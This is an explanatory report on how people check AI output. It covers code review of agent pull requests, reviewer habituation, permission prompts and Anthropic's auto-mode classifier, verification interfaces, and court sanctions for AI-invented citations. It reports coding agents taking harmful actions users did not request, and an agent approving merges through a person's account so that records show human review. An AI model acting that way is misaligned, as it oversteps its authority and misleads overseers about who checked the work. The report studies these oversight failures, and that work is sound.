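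- **Dates.** Duma and colleagues used AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests. The part they studied covers December 2024 to July 2025, according to Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. In mid-2025, Agarwal and colleagues' figure was still above 50%.
- **Outcomes.** Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged pull requests. Duma and colleagues also counted those that were still open or that someone had closed without merging.
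- **Projects.** Agarwal and colleagues sampled projects in which both agents and people had opened pull requests. When Duma and colleagues looked only at such projects, human participation in agent pull requests rose from 16% to 30%. In the remaining projects, it was about 10%.
- **Silent approvals.** Duma and colleagues treated every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all pull requests had only this kind of human review.

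Duma and colleagues found no human participation in 69% of pull requests written by people, while Agarwal and colleagues found no human review in 14%. Because both figures are for human-written code and Agarwal and colleagues' rate barely changed over time, differences in samples and definitions must account for most of the gap of 55 percentage points.

Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Duma and colleagues found that humans participated in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human ones in the same projects. Agarwal and colleagues found a large difference between the two groups in mid-2025 that had disappeared by early 2026. Both studies therefore include a period when people reviewed agents' code about as often as each other's.

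The decline that Agarwal and colleagues found is probably real, because they used the same definition throughout. The share of projects that merged every agent pull request unreviewed also fell, from 34% to 13%, and the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. A change in what agents work on could explain part of the decline, because projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review but only 25% of their bug fixes.

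Review practice also varies a lot between projects. Russo found that 58% of the merged agent pull requests in the AIDev data were merged within six minutes of opening, which leaves little time to read them. But in the five projects compared in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), an account other than the author's reviewed or commented on 89% of agent pull requests. Those projects were stricter with agents than with people. When no one else had approved a pull request, they merged 61% of those from people, usually because the author merged their own, but only 12% of those from agents.

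### Who counts as a reviewer

The coding agents Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer who launches Codex and comments on its change therefore appears in the record as an author commenting on their own work, whereas the same comment on a change by Devin would appear as a review by someone other than the author.

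Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review. The figures below weight each project equally and cover the whole period, so the shares merged without human review are higher than the 12% and 14% above.

| People in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
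| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who launched it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent is only a tool, its user is the author, and the share for agent pull requests drops to 25.4%.

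A review by the agent's user probably catches more errors than an author's review of their own code, but fewer than a colleague's review. The user didn't write the code, so they may notice mistakes that its author would overlook. But they did write the request, so if they forgot to mention sale items, they may not notice that the code doesn't handle them, while a colleague might.

A comment from a person's account may not involve any checking. Duma and colleagues found that 28% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to AI agents, such as a command to fix the formatting. Their category for real human review also includes short notes such as "thanks".

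An approval may not come from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied his own start-up, Bashi AI, which had three engineers. From 3 October 2026, its rules required a passing test and an approval from someone other than the author. Over the next two weeks, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine updates by bots, met these rules. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account.

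In some of these cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent, but nobody recorded which were which. GitHub showed all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji, so a study based on its records would have counted them as human review. One small company can't show how common this is elsewhere.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. Bodkin and colleagues propose a test of human involvement in AI research. An auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop.

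### Do reviewers get used to approving?

Habituation is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny after many similar approvals. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 11,429 reviews of agent pull requests, also from AIDev, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The study compared each person's early reviews with their late ones.

Reviewers approved AI-written pull requests 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Average pull request size hardly changed, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell.

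The 14.5-point figure overstates the change for a typical reviewer because it gives more weight to people with many reviews and compares only the two ends of the range. With each reviewer weighted equally, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second half. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and didn't change for 20%.

Better code would also raise the approval rate. If 28 of the first 100 pull requests deserve approval and 42 of the last 100 do, a perfect reviewer's approval rate rises by 14 percentage points without the reviewer being any less careful. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code needs fewer comments too, so the drop in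 comments fits both explanations.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, tested whether the review comments got worse. It found no clear decline in variety of vocabulary, technical detail or suggestions for improvement, although habituated reviewers might be expected to write vaguer or more repetitive comments. It also found that approvals rose, but it used the same reviews as the earlier study, so this is a recalculation rather than independent confirmation.

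The average comment also stayed about the same length, at 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The first study had reported that reviewers wrote 28% fewer words per review. Together, these results suggest that reviewers wrote fewer comments per review but kept them about as long.

In the follow-up, changes in approval rates also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, which contradicts the idea that a decline in language gives early warning of careless approvals. Individual reviewers did change their style over time, but in different directions.

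Reviewers could be habituating even though Agarwal and colleagues found a rise in review, because more agent pull requests can get a human review while each reviewer looks less closely. Bodkin and colleagues report a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown and human comments per line have fallen.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

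What people do may differ from what they report. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex.

### AI code reviewers

At He and colleagues' company, AI now reviews more pull requests than people do, so it matters whether its reviews find errors. Most studies measure this only indirectly, such as by whether developers merge the code or respond to the comments.

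*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset that had comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Developers merged 45.2% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. This doesn't show that AI reviews are worse, because people are unlikely to comment on or merge a change that nobody on the project wants, whatever the AI reviewer writes.

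Chowdhury and colleagues also read the AI comments on 98 pull requests that developers had closed without merging. In 59 of them, fewer than a third of the comments dealt with something important, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. The researchers used keywords to find important comments, so they may have missed some.

A larger study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. It links AI agents' participation in reviews to faster decisions, but not to better reviews.

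The share of AI code review comments that developers act on varies widely between studies. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which 60–70% of language models' comments remained unresolved. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool.

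One reason for the spread is that "resolved" may only mean that someone closed the discussion. If an AI reviewer writes that a refund function ignores sale items, a developer can mark the comment as resolved without changing the code. A developer may also have good reason to ignore a comment. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers complained about AI reviews that missed important issues, were too long or made too many comments.

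Some apparent false alarms turn out to be useful. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gave AI reviewers plausible patches, some of them wrong. It describes 27 false alarms, in which a reviewer rejected a patch that counted as correct. In nine of them, the patch had the same defect as the official human fix, so the reviewer may have found a real error that the project had missed.

AI reviewers also often check code from the same developer's models, so they may share some of the coding agent's errors.

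### Approving an agent's actions

A pull request can wait for review, and developers can usually undo it later. But coding agents also run commands as they work, and a command that deletes a database may do permanent damage. Many agents therefore ask for permission first. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, shows the user the command to approve or reject.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they have something substantial to read. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

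To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing harmful ran even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

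| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped only 0.6% more of the dangerous commands than the classifier did alone.

The share of dangerous commands that testers rejected also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after at least 50 prompts. This looks like habituation. Better code can't explain the drop, because all of these commands were dangerous. However, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster or less carefully from the start.

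The 13.6% is probably too low for people working on their own projects. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The comparison also leaves out safe commands that were wrongly rejected, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures for both kinds of error. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving. It works in two stages:

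| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick first check | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With a second, slower check of flagged actions | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the false rejects but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier blocks about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones. A false reject does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

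Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work. An AI model judged how harmful each action was.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, commissioned the experiment and published it in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers. An agent that stops less often can do more work, and Anthropic advertises in the same post that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

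The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the experiment's weaknesses probably don't explain all of it. The result supports replacing prompts that people approve out of habit, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with someone who carefully examines a few risky commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

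## Interface features that help people check

People who approve a chatbot's answer or an agent's command often have little else on screen to help them judge it. Designers have tried adding sources, explanations, confidence scores and compulsory pauses. A feature helps if people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Many studies measure only how much people say they trust an answer, which can change without affecting what they accept.

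### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered every question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

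| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the most useful comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources to an explanation raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected by about 6 percentage points and slightly raised the share of right answers they accepted.

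Removing the explanation would help people catch more errors but also lead them to reject more right answers. If these rates stayed the same for a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, people would end up with the right answer 74% of the time with both sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would be better only if the chatbot were right less than about 57% of the time. All the rejection rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.

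Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people did open one, they rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open them. They also took about twice as long. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. People still accepted most of the wrong answers after opening a source, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

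People were also more sceptical of answers with visible contradictions. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of these answers and 83.3% of the other wrong answers with explanations. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would lead people to reject a right answer.

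### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can make an answer more credible even if nobody looks at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links from a web search for the answer, while others saw unrelated links taken from other people's questions.

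Even irrelevant citations raised participants' trust in an answer, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants could hover over a citation to see its link address, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked an irrelevant citation, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

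This study measured only trust, not whether the chatbot's answers were right, so it can't show that irrelevant citations make people accept more errors. But citations that raise trust until someone checks them are a problem, because Onweller and colleagues found that many don't support the text they are attached to.

### A passage, the whole text or an explanation

Opening a link and searching a long page takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. An interface can reduce the effort of checking by showing the relevant passage instead of a link.

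Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. For example, the system might give the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada. One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the extracted fact, and a third group saw only an AI model's explanation of the fact.

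The percentages in this table follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates in the study.

| Evidence | Average time per judgement | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 98% |

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, with no significant difference, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people with the full article would, at these rates, miss about 26 of the wrong answers and reject about 82 of the right ones. People with the paragraphs would miss about 19 and reject about 143, and people with the explanation would miss about 60 and reject about 17.

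People checked answers faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, but they weren't clearly better at catching errors without rejecting right answers. They may have rejected right answers because the paragraphs didn't contain everything needed to confirm them. The paragraphs worked well for short facts such as a location, but people with the full article did somewhat better on lists and summaries that combined several parts of the text. A link from each paragraph to its place in the article might help people confirm some of the right answers they would otherwise reject.

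The test put AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer. Even so, the model's output sometimes contradicted a wrong answer. A model prompted to look for errors might have helped people more, but the explanations that chatbots usually attach to their own answers also support those answers.

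### Showing how a number came about

An interface can show how an AI system calculated a figure from data, which helps people check it when there is no source passage to support it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does this for data on visits to a website. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of mobile shoppers in South Africa abandon their shopping carts, the user can point at the number to see a panel with the calculation. It shows that 67.3% put something in the cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3%.

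In one experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 to 3. The wrong statements averaged 1.63 when people saw no evidence, 0.03 when they saw the program code behind the statements, and −2.17 when they saw a panel that marked the error in red. People also rated the correct statements higher with the panel than with no evidence.

The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions. The red marks were also always correct, so people could do well just by following the colours. The experiment shows that people notice a marked error, but it doesn't show what they do when a checker marks a correct claim as wrong or misses an error.

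More detailed evidence can also lower people's trust in a model without changing how they use its text. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026), 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written text about Mars missions with two interfaces. One showed the source text for a sentence. The other split the chatbot's answers into claims, matched each with evidence from the papers, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out. With the second interface, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but the researchers kept about as much of the AI's text as they did with the first.

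The study measured how much people edited, not whether their edits were right, so keeping the text may not have been a mistake. Participants also had only about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. They found the more detailed interface harder to use, but its list of omitted claims is one of the few features that could help a reader notice what was left out.

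### Showing uncertainty at different levels

An interface can also show how unsure the model is, based on its token probabilities or its stated confidence. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty, and each of the others saw one of these displays:

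- a single percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 48.3% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 44.9% |
| Arguments | 82.0% | 48.1% |
| Words | 88.6% | 42.7% |

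None of the displays made people more accurate or better at rejecting wrong answers. Only the word shading significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI overall, and it made them agree more often.

Two of the displays seemed to prompt people to search more often when an answer was wrong. People shown the diagram searched the web to check 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. Those shown the single percentage reported searching to check 51.2% of wrong answers and 39.7% of right ones. The difference was not significant with the word shading or with no display. A useful warning would lead to more searching on wrong answers, as these two displays seemed to, but separate tests within each group don't prove that one display directs searches better than another.

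The diagram also reduced searching overall, from 34.2% of answers to 24.7%. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people treat such a diagram as a substitute for checking. But when an answer was wrong, people with the diagram still searched about as often as the group without a display searched on average. The two groups were also about equally accurate. The diagram may therefore have mostly reduced searches on correct answers.

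More searching helped little because the questions were hard. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. The percentages were also the model's own estimates, which tend to be overconfident.

Word shading can also mislead because a word's probability depends on phrasing as well as facts. If a model gives "14" a probability of 50% and "fourteen" 30%, the display marks "14" as 50% uncertain, even though the two wordings together give 14 days a probability of 80%. The display then marks in red some words that don't need checking.

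### Confidence labels and source icons

Warren and colleagues tested simpler indicators on a much larger group of 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or no indicator.

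People rated an answer's accuracy on a five-point scale before learning whether it was right. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people could barely tell them apart. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence one 3.62, so the indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Its effect was similar for right and wrong answers, and differences between the types of indicator were small.

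The type of indicator no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was right. However, trust fell further on average among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator than among those who had seen a low-confidence one. The experiment measured ratings and trust, not whether people would act on an answer. It also couldn't test whether sources help people check, because participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the icons.

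Interviews with eight other people suggest why confidence indicators are hard to use. Some thought a percentage meant the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how much of the answer was right or came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." A designer who shows "85%" should at least explain what the number means. Several interviewees also wanted to see the quoted part of a source so they would have less to look up.

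### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some interfaces use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these designs to aviation and medicine. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Suppose an employee reviews refunds that a shop's AI assistant proposes. With a commit-first design, the employee reads the customer's request and the policy, records a decision, and only then sees the assistant's proposal. If the two differ, the employee looks again. With a forced pause, the proposal appears only after a delay, which gives the employee time to think. A third design shows the proposal at once but requires the employee to write down why it might be wrong.

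According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing designs made automation bias worse.

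*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the designs that reduce overreliance most also tend to be the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. These complaints have some basis. An employee who must decide alone before seeing the assistant's answer saves no time by using it and gets only a second opinion. If one proposal in ten is wrong, a pause before every proposal delays nine right ones for each wrong one. A customer who asks a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer can only guess if the interface requires them to answer first.

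Commit-first designs therefore suit rare decisions where mistakes are expensive and the people deciding could reach an answer themselves. The shop could use one only for refunds above $1,000. Shaw and Nave's experiment with pay and feedback suggests that better incentives may have a similar effect without the delay.

### What a designer can use

For most answers, the design best supported by evidence is to show the relevant source passage beside each claim. If a shop's AI assistant writes that refunds cover sale items, the customer should see the line of the policy about sale items, with a link to the full page. With only a link, the customer has to search the page for that line. A persuasive explanation makes an error harder to catch.

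*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) criticizes ChatGPT and NotebookLM because their citations give readers access to sources but don't show which parts of a summary are doubtful, so readers don't know where to start checking. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes two research systems that do mark such parts. InkSync highlights text that seems to add new information and prompts the user to verify it, and GenAudit marks errors and suggests corrections.

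Marking suspect claims can save reviewers time, but they will miss more errors if they check only those claims. Suppose a report has 20 claims and one is wrong. At the 33 seconds per judgement that Irons and colleagues measured for passages, a reviewer who checks every claim takes 11 minutes and catches the error 81% of the time. The checker that Hobbs and Hinson tested would mark about four claims, including the wrong one 77% of the time. A reviewer who checks only those four takes a little over two minutes and catches the error about 62% of the time.

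Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the error would do. The calculation also holds only if people judge marked claims as well as they judged the facts in the experiment, and none of these studies tested passages together with imperfect marks. Readers may assume an unmarked claim has been verified, so the interface should make clear that unmarked claims can still be wrong.

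## What unchecked errors cost

Court rulings are the best record of the damage unchecked AI errors cause. When a judge penalises a lawyer for an invented citation, the judge usually explains what the lawyer failed to check, who lost time and how much somebody has to pay. Evidence from other fields includes refunds, simulations and error counts, but few of these measure the damage in money.

### Mata v. Avianca

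Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight to New York. The airline argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023, his lawyers replied with a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

Judge Castel's June 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes several missed chances to catch court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who wrote the brief knew of free websites where he could look up decisions. He searched for one of the invented ones, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, but he assumed that ChatGPT had a source he couldn't reach. It is unclear from the order whether he searched before or after filing the brief. A colleague signed the brief after reading it for style and grammar. He opened none of the cited decisions, because he trusted the lawyer, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

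Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court searched too, then ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies, and they filed excerpts of the invented decisions. The Varghese excerpt began with a claim over one man's death, then described another man whom an airline had refused to let board. Its docket number belonged to an unrelated case. ChatGPT had also told the brief's author that Varghese was real, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), an analysis of court orders by a company that sells legal data.

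The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000. Judge Castel based the penalty on bad faith and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April. The amount therefore reflects their conduct after the error came to light more than the harm it caused.

### The duty to check what you sign

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before they used AI to write them. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its claims are supported by existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it. Vaquill quotes two appeals courts on how this duty applies when lawyers use AI. One held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. The other held that the breach occurs when a lawyer signs and files, so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a program made up a cited case.

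The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI is less definite. It requires "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", which depends on the tool and the task (LawNext, 2024). Specialised legal tools also hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), so a lawyer who takes the opinion to mean that these tools need little checking could miss errors.

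Checking that each cited case exists is also not enough. In *Williams v. Honl*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2026) considered an Oregon brief that cited nine cases. For six of them, the brief included nonexistent quotations or legal claims that the case doesn't plausibly support. Most of the six were real cases, so a simple lookup would have missed those errors. If the same lawyer files the replacement brief, she must certify that she wrote it without generative AI, read every source it cites and confirmed that each one exists. Lagesen added that having AI generate a brief and then merely checking its citations "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law".

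Generative AI can invent evidence as well as case law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to find the error, because no legal database could have exposed it.

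### 2,184 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the list held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill.

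These are not 2,184 sanctions against lawyers. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. Many courts just issued a warning. Vaquill's count of the American entries gives this breakdown:

| American entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
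| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' cases with a fine or fee award | 158 |

The median fine or fee award in the lawyers' cases was $3,000. The data can't show which AI tools are most dangerous, because the tool is unknown in 79% of those cases.

People without a lawyer account for most of the American entries, and they have to submit accurate information too. In June 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court threw out a case in which the people bringing it had admitted to filing fabricated citations and then, less than 12 hours later, filed more. The State of Oregon's *Oregon Supreme Court issues its first orders related to AI* reports that they had partly relied on Google Scholar to check their work.

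Invented law has also appeared in rulings. Charlotin's list includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because it relied on authorities that don't exist. It also includes a case in which Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order, and it names both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. The parties then have to argue the matter again, even if neither did anything wrong.

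A separate tracker in Britain reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### The largest penalties

The largest American penalty on Charlotin's list in October 2026 was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs for the plaintiffs cited 15 cases that don't exist and attributed eight invented quotations to real sources. The penalty had two parts:

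| | Amount |
|---|---|
| 15 invented cases at $500 each | $7,500 |
| 8 invented quotations at $1,000 each | $8,000 |
| The opponents' lawyers' fees | $94,704 |
| Total | $110,204 |

The lead lawyer owes about $96,000 of the $110,000 penalty. The rest is owed by a local lawyer who hadn't written or signed the briefs but was required by local rules to take a meaningful part in the case. After the opponents pointed out the false citations, the plaintiffs' side removed them but left the legal claims in place without support. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, the judge found no evidence that the lead lawyer had checked the amended briefs and called the removal a cover-up.

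The fines for each false item come from the Oregon Court of Appeals. The federal judge added the fees because lawyers might otherwise decide that the fines were worth paying. A rough calculation supports this concern. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, 2% of the citations in an AI draft name invented cases and another 2% contain invented quotations. Looking up a case takes a minute and costs $5, but avoids $10 in fines on average, so it saves money. Reading the case takes 20 minutes and costs $100, but avoids only another $20 in fines, even if opponents catch every false quotation. With the fees included, the *Couvrette* penalty came to about $4,800 per false item. At that rate, reading each case would avoid about $96 in penalties, almost as much as it costs.

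Other recent penalties are much smaller. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a $30,000 fine in March 2026 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). A Canadian lawyer had to pay Ontario's legal regulator C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). In New York, a judge ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

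### Invented references in research

Researchers can measure the problem better than courts can, because they can scan every paper in a collection, including those with no errors. The largest such count covers about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues (2026) found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports. The share of affected papers rose about tenfold:

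| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Even the latest rate is below 0.4% of papers. But this is probably an underestimate, because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a standard identification number, which an invented reference may lack.

Studies of conference papers also found a recent rise in references to works that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one such reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference. The researchers who publish at these conferences are experts on language models, so ignorance of hallucination is unlikely to be the main cause.

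In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed by hand that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. At the field's main American conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One reference gave the title of a real paper but named the wrong authors, all of them well-known researchers in the field. A reader who searched only for the title would find the paper and might not notice that the people who wrote it were not credited.

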